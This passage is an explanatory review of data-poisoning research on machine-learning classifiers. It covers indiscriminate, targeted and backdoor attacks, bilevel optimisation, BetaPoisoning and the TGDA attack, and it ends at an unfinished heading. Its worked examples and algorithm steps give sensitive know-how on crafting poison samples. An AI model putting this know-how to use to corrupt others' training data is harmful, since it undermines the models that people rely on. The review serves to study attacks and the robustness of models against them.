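# Data poisoning beyond linear classifiers: model size, attacker knowledge and data inspection

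## What data poisoning is and what it would mean for it to scale

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, called poison samples, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input when the model is used, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign so that a classifier misreads it.

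The attack is possible because few organisations produce all their own training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts ordinary computer security, which uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away from a system, with dataset building, which takes in material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. Spam filters were one of the early cases. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a firm that floods people with spam containing a competitor's name until the filter associates the name with spam and discards the competitor's genuine promotions. Nelson and colleagues had described attacks of this kind in 2008. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users in 2016.

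Incidents like Tay required no computation by the attackers. Much of the research examines how much an attacker can achieve with a limited number of well-chosen poison samples, and how much computation it takes to choose them.

### Training, linear classifiers and neural networks

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label $y$, such as "dog". A set of numbers inside it, the parameters $\theta$, determines which label comes out. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. A loss function $\ell$ gives a high score when the classifier's output for an example is far from the correct label and a low score when it is close, and the training program looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples. Cinà, in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, his doctoral thesis of 2022–23, writes this as

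$$\theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i, \theta).$$

The usual way to minimize the loss is gradient descent. The program finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the parameters a small step that way, and repeats. Afterwards the owner measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, data kept out of training. The loss is a sum with one term for each training example, so an attacker who adds or changes examples moves its minimum.

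A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The boundary between the classes is a straight line when there are two features and a plane when there are more. The two linear classifiers that recur in the poisoning literature, the linear support vector machine and logistic regression, differ mainly in their loss. Both have a loss surface shaped like a single bowl, so training on the same data produces essentially the same classifier every time.

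A neural network stacks several layers of weighted sums and passes each sum through a non-linear function, often one that simply replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the decision boundary bend around the data, but it also creates a loss surface with many valleys. Gradient descent usually finds a good valley, though not necessarily the best, and which one it finds depends on the random starting values and the training settings. The outcome of training is therefore much less stable than a linear classifier's, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict what a poison sample will do.

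Many people who use neural networks download one that somebody else has trained, freeze the layers that turn an image into a list of features, and fit only a final linear layer to their own data. They are training a linear classifier, although the system as a whole is a neural network. Results from this setting, a form of fine-tuning, provide little evidence about networks whose parameters all change during training, so the two kinds of result need separate treatment.

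### Three goals

The surveys sort data poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, of which there are three. A classifier that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of parrots, an example from Cinà and colleagues, can illustrate all three.

In an indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, the attacker tries to raise the model's error across ordinary inputs. For example, she might relabel some training photographs of dogs as parrots and some of parrots as dogs. This shifts the classifier's decision boundary, so it makes more mistakes on new photographs of both animals.

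A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one chosen input, or a few. For example, an attacker chooses one photograph of a dog and, without altering it, places poison samples that bend the boundary around it so that it falls on the parrot side. Nearly every other photograph still gets the right label.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called the trigger, here a yellow sticker, to a small share of the training photographs and labels those photographs "parrot". The trained model handles ordinary photographs correctly but calls any dog with a yellow sticker a parrot. Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor requires the attacker to place the sticker on inputs when the model is used, but she can then change the model's answer on any input she can reach.

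An owner's routine checks are much more likely to reveal some of these attacks than others. A successful indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on the validation set, which is the first thing an owner looks at, so the attacker wants damage that is large but not so large that the owner never deploys the model. Targeted attacks and backdoors leave that accuracy almost unchanged. There is also reason to doubt that larger models are necessarily safer from backdoors. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original backdoor attack assumes a model flexible enough to fit both the real task and the planted one, and large networks are very flexible.

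### The attacker's problem on two levels

The standard mathematical statement of poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation that contains another optimisation. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, write the indiscriminate version for a single poison sample with features $x_p$ and label $y_p$ as follows:

$$\max_{x_p}\; L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \theta^\star)$$

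$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup \{(x_p, y_p)\},\, \theta\big), \qquad x_{\mathrm{lb}} \preceq x_p \preceq x_{\mathrm{ub}}.$$

The first line gives the attacker's goal, which is to maximise the loss $L$ on clean validation data. The second line describes the victim's ordinary training, which minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean training set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ plus the poison sample. The last condition keeps each feature within permitted limits, so that a pixel, for example, stays between black and white.

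The two lines meet in $\theta^\star$. The poison sample does not appear in the attacker's objective at all, and it affects the validation loss only through the parameters that training produces. To improve the sample step by step, the attacker has to know how those parameters would shift if she moved $x_p$ slightly. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{x_p} L = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta} L(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, \theta^\star).$$

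The second factor is easy to compute. The first is the hard one. At the end of training the slope of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero. If $x_p$ moves, the slope is no longer zero, and the parameters must move too in order to bring it back. Working out by how much gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta^\star}{\partial x_p} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_p} \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L},$$

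where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters.

Each trial poison seems to require retraining because the formula holds only at trained parameters. Once the attacker has moved her sample, the old parameters no longer solve the victim's training problem, so she must train again before taking the next step. If she takes a hundred steps for each of 75 samples, she trains 7,500 models. Even small problems can take hours. Cinà and colleagues timed an existing bilevel attack on a logistic regression classifier that told frogs from ships. With 300 training images, the attack took about four hours and forty minutes on average to produce 75 poison samples.

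The Hessian also takes time and memory to compute and invert. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note that the time is proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and the memory to the square. Logistic regression on images of 28 by 28 pixels has 785 parameters, so its Hessian has about 616,000 entries and fits into 2.5 megabytes at four bytes an entry. For a network with one million parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian has a trillion entries and fills four terabytes, and inverting it takes about two billion times as many operations.

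The repeated training and the huge Hessian matrix, however, come from one way of solving the problem. Some approximations avoid storing the Hessian, and others follow only a few steps of training. Goldblum and colleagues treat the other poisoning methods in their survey as heuristics that give a usable answer to this same bilevel problem without solving it. The simplest backdoor skips the calculation, since the attacker just pastes in a ready-made pattern and changes some labels.

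Targeted attacks and backdoors fit the same mould with a different first line. In the survey by Cinà and colleagues the attacker's objective becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^\star) + L(\mathcal{V}_t, \theta^\star),$$

where $\delta$ stands for the changes she makes to her poison samples, $\mathcal{V}$ is clean validation data and $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the target inputs with the label she wants them to receive. For a backdoor the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$ also carry the trigger. The inner problem, ordinary training, stays as it was.

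The attackers' objectives suggest that targeted poisoning might be easier than indiscriminate poisoning. In the indiscriminate case, the attacker tries to raise the model's loss on pictures of dogs and parrots, while training lowers it on other pictures from the same distribution, so all the clean examples hinder her. In the targeted case, the first term of her objective is something the victim also wants, and she needs only one exception. This argument rests only on the form of the equations, and experiments are needed to show how large the difference is in practice.

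### Where the question comes from

According to the timeline in the same survey, the first indiscriminate poisoning attacks date from 2006. They came out of computer security and relied on rules of thumb for misleading particular programs. Attacks on support vector machines introduced the bilevel formulation in 2012. Targeted attacks and backdoors on neural networks followed in 2017. That year, Muñoz-González and colleagues also found a way to propagate gradients back through the training steps, which made the bilevel approach feasible for small networks, though it still took a lot of computation.

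Cinà and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper that poisoning linear classifiers doesn't require bilevel optimisation, which the title likens to taking a hammer to a nut. They replaced the two-level problem with a quick heuristic that never retrains the target model, and reported at least comparable damage to that of bilevel attacks. They tested it on linear support vector machines and logistic regression, using two or three classes at a time from two standard collections of small images. In their conclusion, they named extending the method to non-linear classifiers as future work.

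They were not alone in seeing a gap there. Goldblum and colleagues had ended their review of attacks that touch only the training data with six open problems, and three of these bear directly on scale:

- Bilevel methods were much better than the cheap alternatives at poisoning networks trained from scratch, but they cost so much computation that problems of industrial size remained "a significant hurdle".
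- Existing attacks implicitly assumed that the attacker knew the whole training set.
- Many attacks worked less well than advertised once the victim's network design or training settings differed from those in the original experiments.

The remaining three were poison samples with truly invisible changes, fair comparisons between methods, and a wider range of goals than targeting one image or all images at once.

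Two years later Cinà and colleagues named computational complexity and unrealistic threat models as the two main obstacles to developing attacks. To address the first, they suggested borrowing from research on tuning training settings automatically, since a poison sample can be treated as one more setting, which the attacker controls. A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do. They objected that two attacks which did lower the accuracy of deep networks required control of almost the entire training set, which made their success unsurprising. They also objected to testing targeted attacks on the same image files the attacker had optimised them for, because a camera in the street never delivers exactly the same file twice. They described the quest for scalable and practical indiscriminate attacks against deep networks as "still open". The shorter article from the same year, which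 contains the dogs and parrots example and is subtitled "Are We There Yet?", concludes that we are not, and lists much the same obstacles along with the need for sounder tests of defences.

These lists agree well, but they are less independent than the number of titles suggests. Cinà, Biggio, Demontis, Pelillo and Roli co-wrote the 2021 paper and both 2022 publications, and the thesis draws on all three. Goldblum and colleagues, a separate group, raised the same points about computation and attackers' limited knowledge, which is better evidence that the problems were real. The lists describe the field between 2020 and 2022 and don't cover what has happened since.

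### Three meanings of "scalable"

The surveys use "scalable" freely and do not always make clear what should grow and what should stay manageable. Cinà's second research question in the thesis is whether poisoning attacks can be made scalable, and a footnote defines an attack as scalable if its execution time can cope with the increasing complexity of the target model. This definition is clear but narrow, because an attack can meet it and still be useless against a large system. Splitting the word into three questions helps.

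The first concerns how much computation an attacker needs to craft the poison samples. The footnote, the cubic time and the four-terabyte matrix all apply here.

The poison budget is the amount of poison the attacker can place. Researchers state it sometimes as a count and sometimes as a share of the training set, and the choice matters more as datasets grow. The 2022 survey classes anything up to 10 per cent of the training set as a small amount. Ten per cent of a 300-image training set is 30 images, which one person could upload in an afternoon, but 10 per cent of a billion images is 100 million. An attack that needs a fixed share therefore gets harder to carry out as the dataset grows, while one that needs a fixed count gets relatively easier.

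The last quantity is the size of the effect, meaning how far the model's behaviour changes for a given budget. For indiscriminate attacks, this is measured by the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. For the other two kinds, it is measured by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. A backdoor's 90 per cent success rate can't be compared with a three-point drop in accuracy from an indiscriminate attack, so the success of one kind of attack is not evidence about the other.

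An attack can scale in the effort needed to craft it without scaling in budget or effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a photo service trains a linear classifier on 10,000 pictures and later replaces it with a neural network trained on 100 million. An attacker relabels pictures at random. Against the linear classifier she relabels 1,000 pictures, a tenth of the data, and accuracy falls from 95 to 75 per cent. Against the network, crafting the attack still takes almost no effort, so it scales perfectly by the footnote's definition. But a tenth of the data is now ten million pictures, far more than she can hope to place, so the attack fails on budget. If she somehow placed them all and accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent, because the network is less affected by wrong labels, the attack would fail on effect too.

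A second attacker wants one particular photograph misclassified. He needs only 50 poison samples, however large the dataset is, and he succeeds in nine attempts out of ten against either model. But to find those samples, he has to retrain the target 500 times. The linear classifier trains in two seconds, so he finishes in under twenty minutes. The network takes a week to train, so he would need more than nine years. His only alternative is to craft the samples on a small model of his own and hope they also work on the large one. That depends on how closely his model and data resemble the service's, and on whether anyone at the service filters the pictures before training.

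## Why linear classifiers can be poisoned cheaply

A linear classifier has one boundary for the whole input space, and every training example can affect where that boundary lies. An attacker can therefore change the classifier's answers in one region by adding data in another. How much this helps her depends on how far out she may place her poison samples, as a calculation with a single feature shows.

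### A line fitted to two clusters

Suppose 100 training points at $x=+1$ have the label $+1$, and 100 points at $x=-1$ have the label $-1$. The owner fits a straight line $f(x)=wx+b$ by least squares, choosing the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between $f(x)$ and the labels. A new point gets the label that matches the sign of $f(x)$. On these clean data the line is $f(x)=x$, which classifies every point correctly.

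Now the attacker adds $k$ poison samples at $x=p$, all with the label $-1$. Solving the least-squares equations again gives

$$f(+1)=\frac{400\,(100-kp)}{D},\qquad f(-1)=-\frac{400\,(100+k)}{D},\qquad D=40{,}000+200k\,(1+p^2).$$

Since $D$ is always positive, the points at $-1$ are still classified correctly. The prediction at $+1$ turns negative exactly when $kp$ exceeds 100. The line then misclassifies all 100 points of the positive class, and accuracy on the clean data falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

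At $p=10$ the attacker needs 11 poison samples, about 5 per cent of the training set. If features must stay within $[-1,1]$, her best option is $p=1$, which requires 101 poison samples, more than the number of clean points in the class.

By contrast, if a model stores the majority label at each location, eleven poison samples at $x=10$ change its answer there but have no effect at $x=+1$. To change the answer at $x=+1$, the attacker must put 101 poison samples at that location, however wide the permitted range of $x$ is.

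The example shows a difference between one linear model and one extremely local model. It doesn't prove anything about linear and non-linear classifiers in general, because squared error is unusually sensitive to distant points and a neural network is not a lookup table.

### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the first bilevel attack on a classifier of practical interest. The attacker copies a training example, flips its label, and moves the copy in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss on validation data. A support vector machine's boundary depends only on the examples near it or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors. As long as a small step doesn't change which examples are in that group, the boundary shifts smoothly and the shift can be calculated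 with a formula. After each step the attacker updates the existing solution, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch.

Biggio and colleagues first ran the attack on artificial data with two features and 25 training points per class. Against a linear support vector machine, the loss had no upper limit as the poisoned point moved outward, so they had to confine the point to a box, and it ended up in a corner. They then attacked a non-linear version with a radial basis function kernel, in which a training point's influence fades exponentially with the square of its distance. This time the poisoned point stopped at a local maximum of the loss, because a point very far away would have had almost no influence on the clean data.

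Biggio and colleagues also tested their attack on real data, using MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits. They attacked only the linear version of the classifier here. With 100 training images of two digits, one poison sample raised the error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, in runs chosen as examples. When they averaged over many random samples and added more poison, the error grew steadily but varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small datasets. They also assume that the attacker controls the labels of the poison samples. They list this as a practical limitation because in a spam filter, for instance, the users decide what counts as spam.

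### BetaPoisoning

This attack and its later adaptation to logistic regression are the two bilevel methods that Cinà and colleagues set out to replace. Their heuristic, BetaPoisoning, drops both the validation loss and the inner training problem. The attacker makes an image that is as typical as possible of one class and gives it the label of another. If the classes are frogs and ships, she might make a very typical ship and label it "frog".

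To measure how typical an image is, BetaPoisoning uses a kernel density estimate. With $y_t$ for the class to be imitated and $\mathcal{D}^{y_t}$ for a set of genuine images of that class, the attacker maximises

$$P(x_p\mid y_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^{y_t}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}^{y_t}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p-x\rVert^2}{h}\right).$$

Each genuine image contributes a bump that is highest at the image itself and fades with distance. The number $h$ controls how fast the bump fades, and Cinà and colleagues set it to the average distance between two images of the class. The sum of the bumps is large where many genuine images lie close together. The formula doesn't use the target's parameters or its loss, so the attacker doesn't need to retrain the target, though she does need images of her own.

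She could adjust every pixel of $x_p$ separately, but BetaPoisoning restricts her to weighted sums of a few genuine images, called prototypes:

$$x_p=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i x_i .$$

The algorithm then runs as follows for each poison sample:

1. Draw $m$ prototypes at random from the class to be imitated, and give each a random weight $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Add up the weighted prototypes and cut off any pixel value outside the permitted range.
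3. Compute the density at the resulting image and change the weights slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the density hardly changes, then attach the wrong label.

The restriction makes the search much smaller. Cinà and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 2 to 30 and found that more prototypes generally gave stronger poison. Thirty worked best on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 15 were enough on MNIST. The attacker therefore optimises 30 variables instead of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), or 15 instead of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

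### Poison in the middle of a class

BetaPoisoning puts its poison samples in nearly the opposite place from the bilevel attack. Cinà and colleagues show this with two features and two well-separated classes. The bilevel objective is highest in a far corner of the permitted region, like the best position for the poison in the worked example, while the density that BetaPoisoning maximizes is highest in the middle of the imitated class. Cinà and colleagues call their solution counter-intuitive and acknowledge that it is far from the true optimum.

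The attack by Cinà and colleagues would fail in the worked example. A poison share of 20 per cent, the highest for which they report timings, would add 50 poison samples to the 200 clean points. Placed at $x=+1$, the centre of the positive class, these samples lower the prediction at that point from 1 to one third, and no clean point's predicted class changes. The same 50 samples placed at $x=3$ would be more than enough to succeed. Yet on images Cinà and colleagues report damage comparable to that of the bilevel attacks, so the example must leave out something important.

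One thing this example omits is the spread of points within a class. The 50 samples at $x=+1$ move the boundary from 0 to 0.5, but this misclassifies no clean positive points because they all sit at exactly 1. In a real class, some images lie near the boundary, and the same shift would misclassify them.

The example also has one feature and 200 points, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments have 3,072 features and 300 training images. With so many features, a flat boundary can nearly always separate all 375 images, poison included, whatever their labels. Cinà and colleagues' explanation, that the attack makes the data impossible to separate with a linear boundary, fits their two-dimensional picture but can hardly be literally true of these image experiments. The classifier can probably fit the mislabelled ships only by giving some pixels large weights, which then distort its answers on new images.

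Regularisation penalises large weights during training, which limits how large they can grow. Cinà and colleagues ran each test at $C=1$ and $C=100$, where a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. The classifiers were less robust at $C=100$. The weaker penalty also favoured BetaPoisoning, which then matched or beat the bilevel attack. These results fit the explanation that large weights make a classifier easier to poison, although the experiments did not test it directly.

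### How much time the heuristic saves

The timings come from small tasks. Cinà and colleagues drew 400 training images from a pair of MNIST digits, or 300 from a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They added 100 poison samples to the MNIST images and 75 to the CIFAR-10 images, so poison made up 20 per cent of each training set. They repeated each run five times on the same type of processor. The table gives average times in seconds for one pair of classes from each dataset.

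| Target and classes | Bilevel, $C=1$ | BetaPoisoning, $C=1$ | Bilevel, $C=100$ | BetaPoisoning, $C=100$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine, MNIST 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 | 149 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 | 460 | 11 |
| Support vector machine, CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 116 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 frog and ship | 16,851 | 9 | 6,386 | 9 |

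BetaPoisoning takes about the same time whatever the target, as expected, since it doesn't use the target. Its speedup over the bilevel attack therefore depends almost entirely on how slow that attack is. The speedup ranges from about 6 to about 1,900 times, with the largest values for logistic regression on CIFAR-10.

The reason is probably the size of the matrices that the bilevel attacks must invert. For the support vector machine, the matrix has about one row for each support vector on the margin, so it cannot grow much beyond the number of training images. For logistic regression, it has one row for each parameter. If running time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, going from 785 to 3,073 should multiply it by 60. The measured time rose by a factor of 64 at $C=1$ but only 14 at $C=100$, so cubic growth does not fully explain the results. Cinà and colleagues also remark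 that bilevel attacks run faster against strongly regularised classifiers. Their measurements support this on MNIST but show the reverse on CIFAR-10.

### Which linear tasks resist poisoning

Some linear classifiers hold up well against much more careful attacks. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested four leading attacks on linear support vector machines and logistic regression, with 3 poison samples for every 100 clean examples and no defence. The four attacks were mostly about equally effective on any one dataset, but their effect varied widely between datasets. The error of a support vector machine rose by 2.4 percentage points on one pair of MNIST digits and by 31.9 points on Enron, a collection of genuine and spam emails.

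To find out whether the MNIST pair was hard to poison or the attacks were too weak, they worked out the best possible attack in a simple case. The data have one feature, both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and poison samples must lie between $-u$ and $u$. The classifier can choose its threshold and which side of it is positive, but not the size of its slope. Under these assumptions and some mild conditions on $u$ and the class centres, an optimal attack puts all its poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong label at each end, as in the worked example. If $u$ and the budget are large enough, the classifier swaps its two sides and gets nearly everything wrong when the classes are well separated. Otherwise the threshold only shifts, and the shift does less damage the further apart and the narrower the classes are.

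For data with many features Suya and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error after the best possible attack:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(h_p^*)\;\le\; L(h_c)\;+\;\epsilon\;\ell_M\big(\mathrm{Size}_{w_c}(\mathcal{C})\big).$$

Here $h_c$ is the classifier trained on clean data, $L(h_c)$ is its loss on clean data, and $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poison to clean examples. The attacker may place poison within the region $\mathcal{C}$, whose size is its width along the clean classifier's weights. The function $\ell_M$ maps that width to the largest loss that one poison sample could cause.

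The poisoned classifier minimizes the total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total is at most the clean classifier's on the same data. The clean classifier's total is its loss on the clean data plus its loss on the poison, which is at most $\epsilon$ times the worst loss on a single point. Classification error never exceeds the loss, so the same limit applies to the error. A task is therefore safe if the clean classifier separates the classes by a wide margin and the attacker cannot add very extreme values.

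Suya and colleagues turn this into two ratios. They divide the distance between the class averages, measured along the weights, by the spread within the classes, and then by the width of the permitted region. Higher values should mean a more robust task. These are their results for the support vector machine, with errors in per cent and increases in percentage points:

| Dataset | Clean error | Error increase | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted width |
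|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Removing the 3 per cent of emails nearest the boundary made the Enron task almost error-free, yet the attack did as much harm as before. The two ratios are much better guides, but for Adult they match the increase in error only when computed on the test examples that the clean classifier got right, which is how Suya and colleagues computed them. Suya and colleagues claim a correlation and leave open whether it is causal.

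They also made a similar comparison to that of $p=1$ with $p=10$ on real images, using the MNIST task with 1 and 7. Poisoning raised the error by 2.2 points when pixel values could go up to 1, by 3.1 points when they could go up to 2, and by 4.4 points when they could go up to 3. No valid image has pixel values above 1, so this shows only that the width of the permitted region matters. The effect is also weaker than in the worked example, where tripling $p$ cuts the number of poison samples needed to a third.

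One of their experiments applies to the common practice of training a linear layer on top of a frozen network. They took features for trucks and ships from networks trained only on clean data, which differed in depth and amount of training, and poisoned only the final linear layer. Better features separated the classes more widely and made the layer less vulnerable. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was $-0.98$.

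### Changing one answer by flipping labels

The results so far concern indiscriminate attacks. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study how many training labels an attacker must flip to change the classifier's prediction on one chosen input, such as her own loan application. The attacker cannot add examples or alter features, and she knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. Gupta and colleagues define the dataset's robustness for that input as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the input the prediction she wants.

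Finding that number exactly is NP-complete. Gupta and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method for all cases would also solve vertex cover, a standard graph problem with no known fast method. So even for linear classifiers, the fast attacks are fast because they find a good answer rather than the best one. However, the proof is about the hardest cases and does not show that the problem is hard on ordinary datasets.

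In practice, a lower bound on the number of label flips needed comes from splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. An upper bound comes from adding many copies of the chosen input with the desired label, training a classifier, and counting how many of the original examples it gets wrong, since flipping those labels would make the data agree with that classifier.

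Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 per cent of the training labels for handwritten digits to about 31 per cent for loan applications. In one case, flipping two labels out of more than a thousand was enough for a 0 to be classified as a 4. The average lower bounds were often close to zero, so the true number remains very uncertain for many inputs. The definition also requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may not produce it. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and trained new classifiers, the chosen digit received the desired label only 17 per cent of the time on average, although the rate was above 95 per cent on several other datasets.

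### What changes with a non-linear model

BetaPoisoning relies on several properties of linear classifiers that a neural network lacks:

- A linear classifier's score for a weighted sum of images, leaving the intercept aside, is the same weighted sum of their scores. If all the prototypes score clearly as ships, a blend whose weights are positive and add up to one does so as well. A network's non-linear functions break this rule, so its score for the blend may be unlike the score of any ingredient.
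- The density is computed on pixels, which are also what these linear classifiers weigh. A network classifies by features that it learns during training, and the densest spot among the pixels need not be a dense spot among those features.
- A mislabelled ship shifts a boundary that all the other ships share. A network can bend its boundary around a small group of poison samples and leave the rest of the class alone. BetaPoisoning's samples form such a group, since Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found them packed closely together near the average of the imitated class. The same closeness makes them easy to filter out.
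- Training one of these linear classifiers again on the same poisoned data gives the same result, and training a network again may not.

These are reasons to expect weaker results on networks, but they don't prove that the heuristic must fail there. The third reason would matter less, for example, if many genuine images fell inside the region that the network bends its boundary around. Suya and colleagues had a related difficulty when they extended their two ratios to networks. The ratios ranked MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly when both tasks used similar small networks, but wrongly when CIFAR-10 used a much deeper one.

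Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022) later applied BetaPoisoning to non-linear models in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*. They point out that nobody had explored its effectiveness there, and that the original used only one kind of density estimate. Gulciftci and Gursoy, the second of whom worked on both papers, describe the 2022 study as examining linear and non-linear models and "demonstrating its effectiveness on linear models". They report no such success for non-linear models. One sentence in a later paper is weak evidence that the attack failed, but they would probably have mentioned a clear success.

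## Lowering the overall accuracy of a neural network

The shortcut that works on linear classifiers has not clearly worked on neural networks, so researchers trying to lower a network's overall accuracy returned to the bilevel problem. Their attacks differ mainly in how they compute, approximate or avoid the derivative $\partial\theta^\star/\partial x_p$, which measures how the trained parameters change when a poison sample changes.

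### Approximating the effect of a poison sample

Implicit differentiation, the method behind the 2012 attack on support vector machines, calculates the shift in the trained parameters from the inverse of the Hessian $H$, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The formula also assumes that training ends exactly at a minimum, that $H$ has an inverse there, and that the minimum moves smoothly when the data change. These conditions hold for a bowl-shaped loss surface but may not hold for a network's. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that researchers have extended such methods to large networks, but without any guarantee that the answers are correct.

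Muñoz-González and colleagues took another route in 2017 with back-gradient optimisation. They replaced the fully trained parameters with the parameters $\theta_K$ that gradient descent reaches after a fixed number of steps:

$$\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_j,x_p),\qquad j=0,\dots,K-1 .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Each step is differentiable, so the attacker can apply the chain rule from the last step back to the first to compute how $x_p$ affects the validation loss at $\theta_K$. She doesn't need the inverse Hessian or to run the inner training to completion. However, a sample that does harm after a few steps may do much less harm to a model that the victim trains to the end. The published attack also crafts its poison samples one at a time.

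Both weaknesses showed up at full scale. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) ran the published code on the whole of MNIST, with 3 poison samples for every 100 clean images. Against a small convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, crafting the poison took 2,153 hours, or about ninety days, and accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points. Earlier tests had used only 1,000 training images. The paper also varied the size of the training set in a task of telling 1s from 7s, while holding the poison at 3 per cent. Both back-gradient optimisation and the 2012 attack did less damage as the training set grew. Results from small subsets therefore overstate the damage these attacks can do on a full dataset, even when the share of poison is the same.

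### Poisoning as a game with two players

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing the poison samples, and the victim follows by training on them. This is still the bilevel problem, but they solve it with a different method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA).

Putting together the two derivatives behind the bilevel attack gives

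$$\nabla_{x_p}L=-\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\right)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L .$$

The attacker needs only the vector $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, not the matrix $H^{-1}$ itself. She can find $v$ by solving $Hv=\nabla_\theta L$ with conjugate gradient, a standard method of successive approximation. Each round requires only the product of $H$ with a vector, which software can compute without constructing $H$. For a network with a million parameters, the program handles four-megabyte vectors instead of the four-terabyte Hessian.

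TGDA also crafts all the poison at once. The attacker trains a second network, a generator, that takes genuine images with their labels and alters the images but not the labels. She adjusts the generator's parameters instead of the pixels, so adding more poison doesn't lengthen the attack. Lu and colleagues first train the generator to reproduce its input, which keeps the altered images close to the originals. They then alternate one step for the generator with twenty ordinary training steps for the target, and finally train a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together.

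The table gives their results on MNIST with 3 poison samples per 100 clean images. Accuracy drops are in percentage points, and the numbers in brackets are crafting times in hours.

| Target | Clean accuracy, % | Drop from flipped labels | Drop from back-gradient | Drop from TGDA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (1.1) |
| Fully connected network, three layers | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 (239) | 1.50 (15) |
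| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153) | 1.11 (75) |

TGDA was 16 to 29 times as fast as back-gradient optimisation and did more damage to all three models. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, by 5.54 percentage points from 94.95 per cent. That attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and Lu and colleagues still call poisoning deeper models computationally expensive.

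The damage was small too. Lu and colleagues would like the drop in accuracy to be much larger than the share of the data that is poisoned, but on MNIST it was smaller. Adding more poison increased the damage only modestly.

They also tested a simpler version of the game, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the victim minimises. This attack failed completely against the networks, and the accuracy of the convolutional network rose slightly, to 99.55 per cent. An attacker can raise that loss just by making her own samples hard to fit, without changing the model's predictions on clean images.

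### Choosing the bad model first

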